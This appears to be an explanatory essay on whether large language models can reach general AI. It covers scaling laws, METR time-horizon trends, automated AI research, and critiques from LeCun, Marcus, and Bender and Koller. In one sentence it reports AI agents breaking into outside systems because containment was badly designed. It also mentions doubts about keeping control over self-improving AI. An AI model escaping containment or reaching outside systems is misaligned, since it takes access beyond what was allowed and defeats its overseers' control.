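# Expert disagreement about generative AI and the argument that large language models are the wrong route to general AI

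## What the experts disagree about

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content after learning from large collections of examples. The best known are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and then usually go through further training. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. Researchers of equal standing disagree about whether LLMs can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some expect LLMs to reach AGI when extended by existing methods. Others think that making LLMs larger and refining them will never be enough, and that the field needs a different kind of system. Experts also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and an expert's view on the route to AGI is a poor predictor of their view on the danger.

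The dispute about the route surfaced in a short public exchange in November 2026. On the 22nd Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, responded on X to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes him as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, whereas general AI only has to match it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied within hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). In a post that NDTV (2026) printed in full, he pointed out that nobody has a "level-5" car, one that drives itself in all conditions with no human help, even though the companies have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive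 in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training.

One user answered that the teenager had 17 years of training. That's a fair correction to the arithmetic, but it also partly supports LeCun's argument, because years of handling objects and watching them move are much of what he thinks LLMs lack. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Waymo's cars draw on more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, which is hundreds of human lifetimes of driving.

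Musk and LeCun had disagreed about this before. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) reported that in April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human "probably, by the end of next year", while LeCun said human-level AI was still far off. LeCun had also used the driving argument against an earlier Musk forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. Musk's date slipped by about a year before he declared victory, and LeCun kept the same example while the models changed a great deal. Both could have their facts right, because Musk was pointing to the best thing a system has done and LeCun to how much experience a system needs before it can do something ordinary.

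### How a current system is made

Much of the argument depends on which part of the system a person has in mind, so it helps to go through the stages.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, often with images and audio too. Software cuts the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Then comes pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares that guess with the token that actually follows. The quantity it tries to make small is the average of

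−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty (in natural logarithms) is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which continues text well but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

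Further training gives the model that inclination. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant. But people can reward an answer that only looks good.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers avoids some of that. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *Safety Report* gives a riddle as an example: dark as night in the morning light, it lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and argued for it. A reasoning model tried a pencil and a candle, rejected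 both as poor fits, and answered "coffee bean". Reinforcement learning matters for the dispute because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, which pure text prediction does not involve. Once training ends, though, the weights ordinarily stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

The last ingredient is ordinary software. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment, and illustrates it with a research agent that works in a browser. The harness splits the question into stages and determines when to stop. It stores notes, provides tools for searching and opening pages, and carries standing instructions such as "prefer primary sources". It also confines the agent to certain websites, makes it ask before submitting a form, checks that the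 cited pages support the claims, and retries when a page fails to load. In its simplest form, the harness is a loop that calls the model, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds back the result and repeats.

The harness can change results a lot. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. The sixfold ratio deserves some caution because the counts are small and the test did not hold computing effort equal. A stronger comparison kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only a package of harness settings; complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. When a critic says that "LLMs" cannot do something and a defender produces a system that does it, they may be talking about different things.

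### Three meanings of general AI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A German commentary on the news site Golem.de, summarised by etailment, objects that a bookkeeping program would already partly meet this definition. That seems unfair, because a bookkeeping program is hardly autonomous. But the definition doesn't specify how a system must acquire its abilities, and because it covers only "most" work, a system could meet it while failing at entire occupations.

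Another definition, used by R&D World, requires a system to match people at virtually any intellectual task. A stricter version requires it to match skilled professionals in their own fields. This is harder to meet than the charter's definition in that it leaves little room for gaps, but easier in that the system doesn't have to outperform the professionals.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle tests, instead defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Suppose a system did nearly all office work superbly because its developers had trained it on millions of examples of each job, but it needed a million more for every new job. It would go a long way towards meeting the economic definition but fail ARC Prize's. A quick learner that had not yet studied anything could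 go a long way towards meeting ARC Prize's definition but would fail the economic one.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the same split in a real system. ARC-AGI-3, a narrow test of efficient learning, puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions it needs. With a harness that let Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored up to 99.9%, and in its highest-effort setting it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, which let it keep only its written notes, its best score was 62.7%. But Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, leaving more than half of them unfinished. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on a benchmark of workplace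 tasks from 44 occupations. ARC Prize stresses that its games are closed and rule-bound, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Some technology executives say AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he believed that Astra met the bar for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had announced AGI months before Astra existed. His definition, as R&D World reports it, was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, so by his own account, systems that meet his definition would fail a more demanding test.

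### What "the wrong paradigm" can mean

Critics often say that LLMs are the wrong *paradigm*. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he used it for an achievement so persuasive that a research community takes its problems, methods and standards from it. The community then works mostly on extending the achievement. In Kuhn's account, anomalies pile up, but scientists drop a paradigm only when they have another to move to. For LLMs, the achievement is a large network trained to predict text, and researchers have extended it by making the network bigger and training it further. A critic who calls this the wrong paradigm may be rejecting any of four things, listed here from narrowest to broadest.

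1. *Text-only pretraining.* The claim is that predicting text, at any scale, leaves out something that general intelligence needs. A person can believe this and be quite content with an LLM that also learns from video or by trial and error. Developers have half conceded the point in practice: the *Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sits nearest to this position. He calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". His complaint is about relying on size, and it doesn't commit him to much about text as such.

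2. *LLMs of any kind.* Here the objection extends to models that handle images and sound as well, because they still learn by reproducing raw data piece by piece. LeCun has called the LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions there, so that it need not account for every pixel or word. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has also come round to the critics' view of LLMs, and has publicly saluted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for arguing it early.

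3. *LLMs with reinforcement learning and a harness.* This critic has to say that the whole equipped system will fall short, which is a much bolder claim. Since current systems have both additions, LeCun's reply to Musk commits him to it. Marcus holds it too, but his case is less clear-cut than it looks. He wants hybrids, in which neural networks work alongside other kinds of component, and a harness that lets a model write and run programs is arguably a hybrid already. In one experimental harness Astra wrote itself maze solvers and planners for the ARC-AGI-3 games. If a system like that reached general AI, both camps would claim it.

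4. *Deep learning as a whole.* On this view no arrangement of many-layered neural networks will do. None of the critics above goes so far. JEPA is deep learning, and Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a specialised predictor of molecular structures that itself relies on a deep network. He comes closest, in that he thinks deep learning insufficient by itself.

When a reasoning model solves a hard new problem with the help of tools, the result counts against critics who reject even language models equipped in this way, but it is roughly what critics of text-only pretraining would have expected.

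### Route and danger

Whether LLMs lead to general AI is one question, and whether AI is gravely dangerous is another. All four combinations of answers have defenders.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks that present methods lead to general AI and that the danger is grave. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits.

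LeCun rejects both halves. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed containment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for the same line of work, are deeply worried, so the experts' standing doesn't settle the question. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, is also sceptical about the danger. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term".

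Huang thinks that LLMs will lead to general AI and that the alarm about AI is overdone. He calls Astra AGI, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. In June 2025, he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying about AI. His position is less optimistic than it sounds because his definition of AGI is easy to meet.

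The remaining combination of views is that large language models are the wrong route to general AI but that AI is still a grave danger, because a better route might turn up at any time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, fits this position reasonably well. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed to him misplaced. His objection is milder than LeCun's, and it did not reassure him about the danger.

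### Two earlier critiques

The field has had similar arguments before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted its connections with experience, and the *New York Times* predicted a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence, as Transformer recounts. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Their proofs still hold. They also suspected that adding layers would not help, which seemed right for more than a decade, but in the 1980s researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, and LLMs descend from those networks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the rival approach, which tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules.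 In a 1965 report and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human expertise depends on bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write out in full. He was largely right about rule-based systems. When researchers in the 1970s turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, they lost whatever the doctors could not put into words. Dreyfus was less accurate about tasks where fast search could replace intuition, such as chess. He had been scornful about chess programs, and he lost to one in 1967.

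## The case that language models lead to general AI

Thirty years after Dreyfus lost to a chess program, another program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed many computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same thing keeps happening in AI. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made quick gains by building in their own knowledge, then lost to two general methods, search and learning, that used far more computation. In his view, these methods win because computation keeps getting cheaper, while built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way.

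"The Bitter Lesson" doesn't mention LLMs, and Sutton has since turned against them. The essay is a good argument against hand-written rules, but it gives no reason to choose between LLMs and LeCun's alternative, since both learn from large amounts of data. People who expect LLMs to lead to general AI need evidence about LLMs in particular.

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's research leaders think large language models are a route to general AI, as does Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They argue that more computation predictably makes a model better at predicting text, and that better prediction has so far brought wider abilities. In their account, reinforcement learning turns those abilities into finished work, and the resulting systems then speed up the research that produces their successors. The argument doesn't require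 LLMs to learn the way children do. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Greg Brockman said months before Astra that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

### What a bigger model gains

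The best-known evidence for the link between computation and prediction is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token that pretraining is meant to reduce. N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

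For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the team's own model Chinchilla, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much of it. A sceptic would point out that this lowers the loss by only 6%, and that the next hundredfold increase would lower it by only half as much. A defender would first subtract the 1.69 that no model could remove. The avoidable loss then falls from 0.25 to 0.12 and halves again with each further hundredfold increase, with no stopping point in the formula. Small differences per token also compound. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the larger model would typically give the actual text a probability about 10^53 times higher.

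Both descriptions of the curve are correct. The disagreement is about how much a drop in loss improves a model's abilities, which the formula doesn't measure. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as an older model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. The formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.99, only about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. It did better than Gopher in college physics (46% against 34%), the same in machine learning, and worse in college mathematics (32% against 37%). Loss is an average over every token, including commas and predictable words, so the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct hardly affect it. A slightly lower loss may therefore accompany a new skill or no new skill at all.

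The formula was also fitted to models of at most about 16 billion parameters, and it leaves out some curvature that its makers saw. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes the confidence intervals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the formula's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

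### A second way to spend computation

Pretraining isn't the only way to improve a model, so the sceptic's reading is less worrying for the case than it would otherwise be. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) treats as the first reasoning model. It worked through a long chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make that thinking productive.

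A simple case shows why this opened a new route. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^k,

which is about 92% when k is 50. A developer can pay for 50 attempts each time the problem comes up. Or the developer can train the model on its successes, so that it gets the answer right more often the first time. A long chain of thought makes a similar trade more cheaply, since the model can notice a mistake and build on what it has already worked out.

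Pretraining still matters because it raises that initial 5%. Brockman argues that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes while learning from trial and error, which speeds up everything that follows. But extra attempts don't help if the model never succeeds, and there is nothing reliable to reward if no program can recognise success.

### What the trends measure

The most cited trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. For each model they fitted a curve of roughly this form:

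probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, not how long the model runs. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

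By early 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test to measure precisely. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks that the model couldn't complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents an updated evaluation with much longer tasks, some of them more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that, in the results, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

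In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for a model. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

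The tasks are a bigger worry. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program scores all of them, that none involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the human sample was too small and too close to METR's circle. METR concedes much of the point about realism, and says in its summary of the 2025 study that models of the time could not reliably do even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

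The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A five-point rise has corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year amounts to a doubling about every four months. The two measures are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, since both draw heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

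### AI that does AI research

Kokotajlo and others think AI research is the ability that matters most. Even if LeCun is right that LLMs lack something essential, AI researchers built on LLMs might help find it, and the systems they build could then find the next improvement. I think this is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't require LLMs to be good at everything.

It would also blur the dispute, since critics could say that the new system proved them right.

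AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on automating AI research. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and repeated the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November instalment (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

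Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers still credited people with nearly all the core ideas behind recent models, except in pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, where one researcher said OpenAI's coding assistant had supplied key insights.

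The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much less optimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete with 80% success take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster than the programmers it timed. If task length doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months to close. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and slower growth would weaken the case more than a low starting point would.

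The two readings of OpenAI's data are compatible. In real research, success seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so agents finish a third of the day-long jobs but still fail many short ones. An agent that fails one in five five-minute jobs has an 80% horizon of about five minutes, however impressive its best work is. The one-in-three success rate is already valuable to a company that can check results and discard failures, but Naam's number is the relevant one if the company wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

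Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. METR reached a different view in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its main finding, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already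 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR considered employees' guesses that they worked up to 12 times faster very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement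 of the redacted evidence.

### How far the trend can carry the argument

The main argument is that the trend will probably continue to general AI, because critics have predicted a barrier for years and none has stopped it. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Marcus replies that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), "and Moore's Law ran out". He cites Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments. However, the best models kept improving after both, and Moore's Law lasted for about half a century, so scaling could also run out eventually but last long enough to reach general AI.

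Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, in early 2026, at four hours on METR's tasks. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double nine more times, which would take three years at one doubling every four months. To estimate whether growth will last that long, we can use a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 for cases where we know only how long something has lasted. If there is nothing special about the present moment, a process that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Counting from 2019, exponential growth in horizons had lasted seven years by early 2026, so the rule gives it a 7/10 chance of lasting another three. But the three-year figure assumes the faster pace, which dates only from about 2024. Since that pace had lasted two years, the rule gives it a 2/5 chance of lasting another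 three.

These extrapolations show how much depends on how the trend is described. They aren't forecasts, since they ignore everything known about chips, budgets and algorithms. The longer trend has also continued through a change of method, from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. That is good evidence that researchers keep finding something new to scale, but weaker evidence that current methods will be enough. Even a year-long horizon on checkable software tasks would not show that the system could do everything else that general AI requires.

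### Data, cost and training for the test

The supply of human-written text is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training budget, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. The scaling formula also assumes new text, so it doesn't predict the same gains from training on the same text again. Defenders answer that developers can add images and video, and that reinforcement learning makes new data from the model's own attempts. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data would block progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. The argument from reinforcement learning is most convincing for code and mathematics, where a program can separate good attempts from bad ones, and much less convincing for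 work whose quality people dispute or discover years later.

Sutton's lesson relies on computation getting cheaper, but laboratories have also been spending much more, and budgets can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but training is only one of a laboratory's expenses, so this narrows the disagreement without settling it. Defenders can also point to how much users value the systems. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These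 answers are hypothetical and come from people unusually well placed to use the tools, so they are weak evidence of whether other employers would pay as much.

Developers know what the benchmarks look like and can train on similar tasks, so scores may rise faster than general ability. One of METR's explanations for the lower 1.4 figure is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The defenders' best reply is that success rates have also risen on OpenAI's internal research tasks, which were not designed as a public test. They can also argue that training on enough kinds of work would eventually cover most of the economy, even if skills don't transfer from one kind to another. Games and mathematical problems that are new to the models are a more direct test of whether skills transfer.

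But some work is hard to treat this way. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, which LLMs would have to take over for the feedback argument to work.

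## The case that text cannot teach a machine how the world works

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a worker can finish entirely at a computer. A critic can therefore accept the whole trend and still doubt that a system trained on text knows much about the things the text describes. Linguists have questioned whether such a system learns what words mean, and LeCun has questioned whether it can predict what happens in the physical world.

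### Meaning and the octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the argument about meaning with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with general praise because praise has usually followed such messages. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to build a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks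 are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system that receives only the expressions cannot learn what speakers intend, however much text it gets.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that this makes the conclusion true by definition. If understanding requires a link to something that the training data leave out, no test result could show that a text-only system understands. But the bear story also implies a prediction. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) restates it as the claim that complicated enough questions must expose the octopus's shallow understanding, and should do the same for models like GPT-4. The prediction looks much weaker now than it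 did in 2020. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they were trained on many people's descriptions of both, whereas the octopus heard from only two people. Bender and Koller can still say that the chatbot doesn't understand its advice, but then we can no longer use their argument to predict which tasks it will fail.

The question is hard partly because "understanding" covers several abilities. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that it is obvious that text is enough for structural knowledge, meaning how words and concepts relate to one another, but not for acting in the world, which also takes motor skills. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) gives a more exact answer for formal languages. Text contains assertions that give indirect clues to meaning, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. A learner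 can use these clues to work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, but there may be no general procedure for doing so if values depend on context, as they do for variables in a program. Natural language also depends heavily on context ("it", "here", "the other one"), although a proof about the worst case doesn't show how often a learner would fail on ordinary text.

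Comparing language models with vision models gives some direct evidence about what text contains. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a vision model does the same for each image. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys findings that a simple linear transformation can bring the two sets of numbers into close agreement, even though the models were trained separately. It concludes that the statistics of text carry an implicit grounding in the world. This is a good reply to the claim that text has no trace of what it refers to. But a model could learn that cups resemble bowls more than they resemble dogs without learning what happens when a cup is pushed off a table.

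### The child's data and the model's

LeCun's main concern is that today's language systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", as he says in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He complains that companies are selling agents that act, yet almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He thinks they need a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Fortune (2026) traces many current efforts to build world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

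LeCun set out his own plan in a 2022 position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, which asks how machines could learn largely by observation, reason and plan, and represent events at several time scales. In the proposed architecture, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from various actions, and a cost module scores the predicted outcomes. An actor then looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

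A plain LLM doesn't work this way, since it produces one token after another without searching for the best outcome. (LeCun also argues that its errors multiply along the way, a mathematical claim that needs separate treatment.) In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he concedes that some systems generate many answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He wants systems to search among abstract descriptions of the world instead of strings of words. He still calls LLMs "certainly a useful tool", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

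To show how little text contains, LeCun compares an LLM's training data with what a child sees. In the recent version of the comparison, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each:

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

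By this count, the child has received more data through the eyes than the model has from its training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

In a slide from March 2024, LeCun (2024) gave the LLM 20 terabytes and the child about 1,100, a ratio of 55. The ratio is now less than two, partly because training sets have grown but mainly because he cut his estimate for each nerve fibre from 10 bytes a second to one. The new figure is easier to defend. Koch and colleagues estimated in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) that a human retina sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But because one assumption can change the comparison this much, it supports only the rough claim that vision is not a small source of data next to text.

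Byte counts also overstate how much information the data contains. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69 per token, or about 2.4 bits, while a token stored in three bytes takes up 24 bits. Ideal compression would therefore shrink the 60 to 90 terabytes of text roughly tenfold. The child's 115 terabytes would shrink too, perhaps by much more, since small children spend a lot of time looking at the same few rooms.

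*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a post in which LeCun responds to this point. He writes of video that "redundancy is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well". (Self-supervised learning means predicting one part of the data from another.) He is right that redundancy is not a defect in itself. Random noise has the most information per byte, but it contains nothing to learn. Extreme redundancy isn't useful either, since a child learns almost nothing from the thousandth hour in front of the same wall. The amount of useful structure in the data is what matters, and neither the raw nor the compressed total measures it.

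People who are blind from birth present a harder problem for the comparison, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still become fully intelligent. They also learn a good deal about sight. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old called Kelli, who raised her hands when told to look up, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces. She also knew that sighted people could perceive things from a distance. She must have learned this largely from how people talked and behaved around her.

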